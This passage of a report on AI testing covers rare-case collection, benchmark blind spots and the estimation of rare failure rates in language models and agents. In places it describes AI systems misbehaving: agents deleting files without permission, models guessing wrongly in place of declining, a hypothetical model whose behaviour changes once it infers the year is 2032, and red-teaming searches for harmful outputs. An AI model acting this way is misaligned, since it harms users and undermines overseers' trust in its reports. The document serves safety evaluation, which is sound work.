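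Newer versions apply the idea to language models. *RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes a form of preference training that narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% without lowering the average result. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts during training by how difficult they are for the model, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. However, difficult prompts are not necessarily rare.

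### Synthetic cases

Simulators can produce dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but ordinary simulated traffic is nearly as uneventful as real traffic. Scenario search focuses the simulation on dangerous situations. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, studied cut-ins, in which another driver moves into a self-driving car's lane. Their simulated driver acts according to weights on distance, time to collision and speed, and a negative weight on distance makes it choose small gaps. The search finds which of eight driving styles is most likely to cause a dangerous event, then adjusts the weights within that style. This method estimated the probability of such events about 10,000 times as fast as plain random simulation.

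In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated drivers around a test vehicle to create danger. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes it hard to learn from the few critical moments because they are scattered among millions in which nothing happens. They removed the safe moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the simulated drivers learned when to act dangerously. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. The result mainly concerns testing and does not show that a car trained on the simulated dangers would drive better.

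Language models can now propose scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two models that run on a laptop to challenge a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model wrote a layout and the other criticised it. After revision, a simulator ran the layout 50 times, and the system used the results to write either a variation on that layout or a new one.

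The language models' layouts caused more failures than random ones, but they covered less of the range of possible layouts. They usually contained the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, and some exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. The obstacles were usually arranged in familiar shapes such as circles and T-junctions. Random placement produced one very difficult layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

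One revision also shows why the simulator was necessary. The revised layout had fewer obstacles near the robot's starting point, which was meant to make it more reliable. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 of the 50 runs, up from 2.

Realism is the main difficulty with all synthetic cases. Reis and colleagues rate the coverage of rare events as poor for simulation and generative AI and limited for real driving, although this is their judgement and not a measurement. A simulator can combine its elements in endless ways, but it will not produce an electric scooter unless someone has added one. Relying only on generated data also risks model collapse.

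### Finding new cases or multiplying known ones

| Method | Can it find a case nobody has thought of? |
|---|---|
| Triggered collection | Yes, if the case causes doubt, disagreement or a near crash |
| Active learning | Sometimes, if the case is in the unlabelled data and the method looks for unfamiliar examples |
| Near-miss reports | Yes, if someone notices the event |
| Communities and specialists | They can supply cases that are new to the developer |
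| Reweighting and group DRO | No |
| Scenario search | Only new combinations of what the simulator contains |
| Language-model generators | Possibly, because the model may know of cases that the developer does not |

The methods work best in sequence. Developers can use a single report of a living claimant whom the register lists as dead as the basis for thousands of synthetic files, with different ages, dates and causes of the error. But if every synthetic claimant phones to complain, the model may learn to treat a phone call as the sign that someone is alive.

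### Effects on real rare cases

Finding or generating rare cases is useful for testing, but training a model on them may not improve it. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of unusual driving situations, 80 of which had safety testing as a goal.

Xu and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons. They trained a driving model on Waymo's collection of rare scenes and tested it on other real scenes of the same kind. They scored the model on how well its planned path matched paths that human experts had rated from 0 to 10. Training on the rare scenes raised the score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding input from more cameras raised it by another 0.08, and letting the model try several plans added 0.09. The gain from rare data is so small that chance might explain it. Xu and colleagues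 ran the experiment to check the scoring method, so it is not a strong test of how much rare data can help.

The hate-speech experiment is more encouraging. Discriminative active learning found 94 real comments attacking the missing groups, and its classifier recognised 55% of such attacks in the test set. Uncertainty sampling also found more of these comments than random choice would be expected to, but it produced a worse classifier, so collecting more rare cases is not enough. The other examples matter too, because the model learns from them which cases are not exceptions.

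### Privacy

Rare records are often easy to trace to a person. Even if a benefits office deletes a claimant's name, her file may show that she is 83, lives in a village of 400 people and is wrongly registered as dead, and her neighbours would recognise her from those details. Counting her file many times in training probably also makes the model more likely to memorise it.

Collecting data can also compromise other people's privacy. The driving system in *CoReVLA* stores where the safety driver was looking when they took over, and Zha and colleagues' software recorded what two employees typed. Removing identifying details, as NASA does, reduces the risk but can remove the detail that made the case unusual. Differential privacy has a similar drawback, because it tends to reduce accuracy most on rare cases.

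Sometimes developers can avoid keeping the record. Once the benefits office understands what went wrong, it can test the system on invented claimants and require staff to contact people before stopping their payments, so it doesn't need to train a model on the woman's file.

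## Why standard tests miss failures in rare cases

Before putting a system into use, developers usually test it on cases they kept out of its training. A good score is strong evidence that the system handles common cases well, but much weaker evidence that it handles rare ones well, even if the developers ran the test properly.

### Sample size

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all cases. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time, solve

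(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, but it would take 30 million tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that it is below one a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes scale as a major difficulty in designing safety tests, which might cover only thousands of examples of a model's behaviour. The same arithmetic limits what test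 mileage can prove about driverless cars.

The rule limits the failure rate over all cases together. For a single case type, only the tests of that type count. If 10,000 test cases have the same mix as real use and the system passes them all, the limits are:

| Type's share of use | Tests of that type | Upper limit on its failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |
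| 0.01% | 1 | 95% |

The last two limits come from the exact formula, because the approximation fails when n is small. If a type makes up one case in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the test contains no example of it, so a system that gets every such case wrong will usually pass with a perfect record.

Repeating a test does not add new cases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, runs each of the 132 coding tasks in the FrontierCode 2.0 test three times, but the 396 attempts still cover only 132 tasks. Another test in the company's index has 70 tasks, and a physics test has 40 questions. A model that solved all 40 could still fail on about 7% of similar questions. These tests are large enough to separate strong models from weak ones, which is their purpose, but too small to rule out uncommon failures.

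### Averaging

A larger test may include enough rare cases and still hide the failures, because developers often report one average across all cases. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 10,000 test cases, and 10 of those cases are of one rare type. If the system began to get all 10 wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.4 points either way, so the drop would look like chance.

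Much of the early evidence on this problem comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different. If nobody labels these kinds separately, a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing, a problem the paper calls hidden stratification.

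In one experiment, researchers examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled each collapsed lung in the test set by whether the image showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs | Score (AUC) |
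|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The score is the chance that the model rates a random image with the condition as more suspicious than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Drains, which are used to treat collapsed lungs, were visible in 80% of the test images that showed the condition, and the model seems to have learned partly to recognise the treatment. Patients with a drain are already receiving care, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The overall score overstated the model's performance on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. These patients made up a fifth of the positive cases, so an average can hide failures even in a fairly large group.

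A second model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90% of the 38 subtle ones. By these figures, cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but accounted for about seven of the twelve the model missed.

Poor labelling is a more likely explanation than rarity for the failure of a third model, which sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. It scored 0.98 on images showing metal hardware and only 0.76 on those showing degenerative joint disease, although joint disease was about four times as common. Only 60% of the joint-disease images were originally labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered this failure unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative joint disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

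### Results by subgroup

One remedy is to score each group of cases separately and report the lowest score, known as worst-group accuracy. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, subgroup results are already an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the American medical regulator.

Even splitting a test's results into two categories can show where models differ. On HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 difficult questions, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole difference came from the knowledge half, where Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%.

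Reporting results by group requires knowing which groups to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding them. In one, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test cases to match. The list will leave out any subgroup that nobody has thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make it obsolete. In another, a reviewer looks for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. This takes less work, but a rare group may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern.

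Software can also cluster the test images by how the model represents them and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of the collapsed lungs in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the clusters hardly differed in how much hardware or joint disease they contained. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that, more generally, clustering can fail because training encourages a model to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to its task, so its internal representation may not preserve the feature that the failures have in common.

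Hospital records do not solve the problem either, because they may omit the relevant feature, such as a small difference in how a machine took the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information most readily available to developers. Group DRO has the same limitation, since it also depends on known groups.

Groups also overlap, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that read mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, made missed findings more likely even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density had a significant association with missed findings. If the results had been reported separately for each characteristic, readers could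 have attributed the missed findings to the wrong one.

Each group must also contain enough cases. With only 38 subtle fractures, the 90% detection rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 76% to 96%. Finer groups contain even fewer cases. Five characteristics with four possible values each produce 1,024 combinations, so a test of 10,000 cases averages about ten per combination, and many rare combinations will have none.

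Worst-group accuracy is also harder to interpret when there are many small groups, since one of them may score badly by chance. If a system has a true accuracy of 95% on each of 100 groups, and the test has 20 cases per group, there is about an 80% chance that at least one group will score 80% or lower. Developers should test the apparent worst group again on new cases before changing the system.

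### What the tests contain

Developers often set aside a random part of the data they collected for training as a test set. This works well for measuring how the model handles new cases from the same source. But whatever kept a type of case out of the training data usually keeps it out of the test set too. For example, a lender's test set contains no rejected applicants who would have repaid.

Wrong labels also carry over into the test set, where they can make a better system look worse. In the earlier benefits office example, cleaning left 88 files of living claimants whom the register listed as dead, and 80 of those files were labelled as deaths. If a test set contained such files in the same proportion, a system that recognised every one of these claimants as alive would score 9% on them, and one that stopped all their payments would score 91%. Reporting results for this group separately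 would help only if someone had corrected the labels first.

Developers of language models rely heavily on public benchmarks, shared sets of questions or tasks that often cover well-documented material. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did well on standardised bar exam questions but often invented answers about local statutes and cases that are seldom cited. A lawyer might need help with those subjects in particular, because the answers are harder to find. They also report that models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse with cultural events in regions that have less text online. Newer models probably know more about both the law and the events, but a high score on the bar exam would not show that improvement.

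Some benchmark designers now do the opposite and remove questions that models answer easily. The 40-question physics test began with 70 questions, and its designers dropped 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers, so a model is less likely to score well because it saw them in training. Both changes make the scores more informative about difficult problems, such as research-level physics, which is hard for nearly everyone. But difficult questions don't necessarily test unusual situations, which can be easy for a person to resolve, as with the benefits claimant's problem that a clerk could solve with a phone call.

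Test designers rewrite or remove ambiguous questions because a fair test needs answers that graders can agree on. This may leave out exceptional situations where the hard part is deciding which rule applies.

### Rewards for guessing

A test's scoring affects what it reveals about rare cases. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. Model B scores higher because some of its guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points.

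Someone guessing a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring a guess scores slightly higher on average than no answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose that a test state a confidence threshold, t, and take away points for errors:

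| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Right | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong | −t/(1 − t) |

A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise decline. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. At 0.9 it costs 9, and at 0.99 it costs 99. Lei and colleagues' formula for when a system should decline gives the same result if unnecessary refusals cost nothing.

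The threshold has to suit the use. At 0.75, a model that answers every question and is right 70% of the time averages −0.2 points, so it ranks below a model that declines every question. That ranking makes sense for decisions about stopping someone's benefits, but not for film suggestions. The scoring also doesn't prevent errors made with high confidence. A system trained to treat the register as correct may assign a 99.9% probability to the claimant being dead, and would answer at any of these thresholds.

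Kalai and colleagues argue that adding separate tests for invented answers will not change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has since added a measure of guessing to its main index, though with a different formula. Its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of the index, 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing. The company's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly.

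Suppose a model knows half the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses every time, its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but its hallucination rate rises from 0% to 100%. With the index's weights, the higher accuracy adds 0.5 points and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 5. Even a small penalty can remove the incentive to guess on that test. But two of the index's other tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, mark each attempt as a pass or a failure, so a failed attempt scores no lower than declining the task.

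Some leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on AA-Omniscience, but that ranking depends on both accuracy and not guessing, so it does not show how often the model guesses.

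The index does reward restraint somewhat. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's high score on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so even cutting it from 59% to zero would add only about 3 points. GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second overall, and was also second in factual accuracy.

A high hallucination rate causes fewer errors on familiar subjects, because a model that knows most of the answers guesses less often. Suppose a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it cannot answer. About 6% of its responses will be wrong on a common subject where it knows 90% of the answers, compared with about 47% on an obscure subject where it knows 20%. A benchmark made up mostly of common subjects would make this model look reliable.

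### Fewer failures, more harm

Developers also measure how often models delete files without permission or otherwise misbehave, and report the rates in documents called system cards. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) notes that recent system cards report less misbehaviour, but argues that total harm can still grow. Most tests and training target common failures that do little damage, and these can become rarer while severe incidents continue or get worse.

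Three people at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, estimated the cost of the mistakes that AI agents made in 25,400 of Apollo's own coding sessions.

| Sessions | Share of estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Costliest 1% | 20% |
| Next 9% | 37% |
| Other 90% | 43% |

Suppose developers halved the damage from mistakes in the 90% of sessions with the least damage, while the damage in the worst 1% doubled. Total damage would fall by less than 2%. A test that counted mistakes would probably show a large improvement, because it would count a ruined database the same as a misnamed file.

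Harm is much less concentrated in these sessions than in the invented example at the start, where exceptional cases made up 1% of the total and caused about 95% of the harm. Fixing common mistakes would have prevented a good part of the harm in these sessions. A very harmful session is also not necessarily an unusual case, because a common mistake can do a lot of damage if it happens in the wrong place.

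Apollo's 25,400 sessions are too few to include the rarest disasters. The data fit two curves well: a power law, which leaves extreme costs possible, and a power law with a cut-off, which makes them very unlikely. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $760,000 under the first curve and about $10,000 under the second.

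## Ways to estimate how often rare failures occur

By the rule of three, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure to show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion uses. They can learn more from fewer tests by deliberately making failures more common, extrapolating from the riskiest requests they have tested, or calculating the failure rate from a model's internal workings. They can also repeat a task to see whether the system handles it the same way each time.

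### Chance in requests and chance in answers

A language model can fail because someone makes an unusual request, or because it happens to give an unusual answer to a familiar one. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one on the next try. The overall failure rate depends on both:

failure rate = Σₓ P(x) × E(x)

Here P(x) is request x's share of use, and E(x), the elicitation probability, is the chance that the model's answer to x is a failure.

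Tests that collect one answer per request reveal little about rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a scam email. When the models always produced the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Phi-4 1.0%. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27%, a difference the single-answer test had barely shown. But sampling this heavily takes more than three million answers per model.

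### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a substitute model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. The estimate for one request is

estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

Testers draw k answers from the substitute. For each answer y, p is its probability under the model they are testing, q is its probability under the substitute, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. They can calculate p and q by multiplying the probabilities each model gives to the answer's successive words.

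Suppose the tested model can give two harmful answers to a request, A and B, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The weight in the table is p/q.

| | Tested model | Good substitute | Weight | Poor substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.001% | 2% | 0.0005 | 20% | 0.00005 |
| Answer B | 0.009% | 18% | 0.0005 | 0.01% | 0.9 |

In 500 samples, the good substitute gives about 100 harmful answers. Each counts for 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. The typical error is about 9%, and plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to get the same accuracy.

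The poor substitute also gives about 100 harmful answers, but nearly all of them are A. There is a 95% chance that B never appears, in which case the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the experiment will usually give the same wrong result. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 18 times the true rate.

The formula requires only that the substitute have some chance of giving every answer the tested model could give. The poor substitute meets this condition, and its estimates are correct on average, but a single run will probably mislead the tester. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that the usual check, which measures how much the weights vary, can miss this problem because it uses only the sampled answers.

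Angell and colleagues built their substitutes by steering the tested model. They calculated the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's. To keep the steered model close to the original, the method can blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. An automatic search chooses the settings.

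The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The reduction is much smaller than in the invented example, probably because real harmful answers take many forms and no substitute makes them all more common by the same factor. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it is weak evidence about much lower rates, such as the published estimate of 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by brute force.

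Errors in judging the answers matter more as failures become rarer. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like about 11 in 10,000, and collecting more samples would not correct the error. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before responding. Extending the method to conversations would require a simulated user.

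Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as one in a billion. They made the substitute model by retraining a copy of the original to make a chosen event more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they needed no examples of the event to start with. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

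The main test used harmless events, such as a particular word appearing in a passage of up to 50 words or word fragments. Yang and colleagues chose them because their true rates are easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary run, the model gives the word a tiny probability, and adding these up gives an accurate rate even if the word never appears. The rate at which an agent deletes a database can't be calculated this way. Retraining also needs a signal that the model is getting closer to the event, which is much harder to define for a deletion than for a word. If the signal leads to only some of the ways the event can happen, the estimate will be too low.

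*Iterative Unalignment* also compares this approach with a method that repeatedly makes small changes to an existing answer and keeps those that bring it closer to the event. The version from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, perhaps because small changes rarely turn one kind of answer into a very different one.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

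Importance sampling estimates the failure rate on requests that testers already have. Once a model is in use, it will receive far more requests than were in the test, so the riskiest one will probably be worse than any the testers tried. Anthropic's forecasting method estimates how much worse it will be.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

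−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−a)

where a and c are constants. Testers measure the elicitation probability of each test request, use the ten highest to estimate a and c, and then calculate Q for a larger n. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Requests (n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

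The probabilities of a harmful answer in the test are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Under the formula, the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, to −2.7 and then −1.8. No request in the test would have looked dangerous to someone who read a few answers to each, but a model that received 100,000 requests would probably get one that produced a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

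Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

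The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

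In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would write one particular sentence of instructions. This is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest request would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

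The largest forecasts covered just under three powers of ten, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion requests in use would mean covering six. Anthropic expects the method to work at that scale but has not tested it there, and a small error in the fitted line causes a larger forecasting error the further the line is extended.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded versions of 309 requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting what happens after a launch, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and both could contain versions of the same request.

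### Estimating from a model's internals

A failure may be so rare that testers cannot find any request that causes it. The Alignment Research Center studies whether researchers can still estimate the failure rate from the model's structure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers were small, with one, two or four layers.

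As a stand-in for failures, Wu and Hilton used cases where the model's top choice for the next word was a particular word. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They ran each model on about four billion inputs of each kind to measure how often each word was the top choice, and picked words with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those rates with only about 65,000 runs.

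Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs, searching for ones that made the target word more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, used random inputs instead. For each input, it recorded the model's internal state just before the output and split that state into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 states, this gives more than four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target word. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

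Importance sampling did best for all three model sizes. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and fitting a bell curve did little better than always guessing the same number. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates. This would be impossible in practice because nobody would know those rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that worked and estimated zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. They also introduced a method that approaches the event in stages. If nine successive stages each have a 1 in 10 chance, which is easy to measure, the event has a one in a billion chance. The staged method did better than quadratic logit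 decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring penalized errors in both directions equally. It could do worse when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, because that favors methods that tend to overestimate.

These results may not carry over to large models. The inputs were strings of independently chosen words, and the output was a single word. Harmful behaviour in real use usually develops over many words or actions, and an estimate for a large trained model has to account for far more internal structure. An assumption of independence that is roughly right at the last layer of a small network could be badly wrong elsewhere.

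The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no value from the input, and the next layer recalculates it and checks whether the two values match. They always match, but a method that describes each layer separately will treat them as two independent coin flips and estimate that they match half the time.

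The organisation continues this work because searching for inputs also has limits. Wu and Hilton mention hash functions, which turn any input into an apparently random string. Finding an input that produces a given string is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in newspaper articles, but the model might detect other inconsistencies. If three parts of the model each checked a different clue, a tester who could see this structure could estimate how often all three checks would pass at once, without writing a convincing article.

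Quadratic logit decomposition beat plain sampling on Wu and Hilton's trained models, but it still had to run them tens of thousands of times. Methods that calculate from the parameters without running the model have so far beaten sampling only in untrained networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported results for one such method on simple networks with random parameters. With about as much computation as N ordinary samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. The method depends on the parameters being random, because training creates patterns that the calculation ignores. The organisation describes trained networks as the next and much harder step.

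### Repeating the same task

Users of an AI agent may also want to know whether it will succeed again at a task it has already done. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured how often the result was the same. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
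| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves four out of five attempts at every task scores 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but people can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time still averages 0.2 over five runs, because it will sometimes succeed or fail four or five times by chance.

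Other measures compare the order of the agent's actions, its costs, and its accuracy after someone rewords the instructions or makes a tool fail. Rabanser and colleagues applied 12 measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the others. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Some smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. Most models handled tool failures well,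 but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

Some kinds of reliability improved, with newer models generally judging their own chances of success more accurately and breaking fewer of the airline's rules. The study used one software setup for each set of tasks, and both sets are small, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability is uncertain. Developers have since released stronger models.

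Five runs can show that an agent is erratic, but they cannot measure how often a rare failure occurs. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 99.5% chance of succeeding all five times. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% on that task.

### When use changes

All these estimates depend on assumptions about what people will ask.

| Method | Assumption about inputs | If use changes |
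|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling of answers | None about the mix of requests, because each estimate is for one request | The estimate remains valid for that request, but new requests need their own |
| Extrapolation | Future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests | The fitted line may no longer apply |
| Estimation from internals | Someone can specify the distribution of inputs precisely | Developers have to repeat the calculation for the new distribution |
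| Repeated runs | The test tasks resemble real ones | Consistency on the old tasks may not carry over |

If only the mix of requests changes, developers who have a separate failure estimate for each type of request can update the overall rate without retesting the model. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 common requests and on 5% of a rare type that makes up 0.1% of use. Overall, it fails on about 15 in 100,000 requests. If the rare type becomes eight times as common, as tax questions did just before the American filing deadline, the rate rises to about 50 in 100,000. Developers could not have predicted this increase from the overall rate alone.

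Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt to trick the tested model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million, but 19% for the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical difference, and the lower figure is too small to check directly. But the rewordings with the highest estimates did soon produce harmful answers under ordinary sampling. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when people word the same request differently.

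People who want a harmful answer will keep changing their requests until something works, so the requests developers collected before release will underrepresent the dangerous ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests estimating failure rates over a deliberately wider range of inputs, for example by adding noise to the training data. This may cover some attacks nobody has thought of, but many of the added inputs will be unrealistic, and the resulting estimate is no longer the failure rate in real use.

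### Known and unknown failures

To estimate how often a failure occurs, testers have to define it well enough for a person or program to recognise it. If that judge always marks a type of failure as acceptable, sampling more answers will not measure how often it occurs. Finding failures that nobody has defined is a separate problem, and adversarial search can help with it.

In an adversarial search, testers look for inputs that make a system fail. Some programs calculate which changes to a request would make a harmful answer more likely and keep the most effective ones. Others use a second language model to write requests and revise them based on the responses. People can also write and revise requests by hand. Developers call all of these methods red-teaming.

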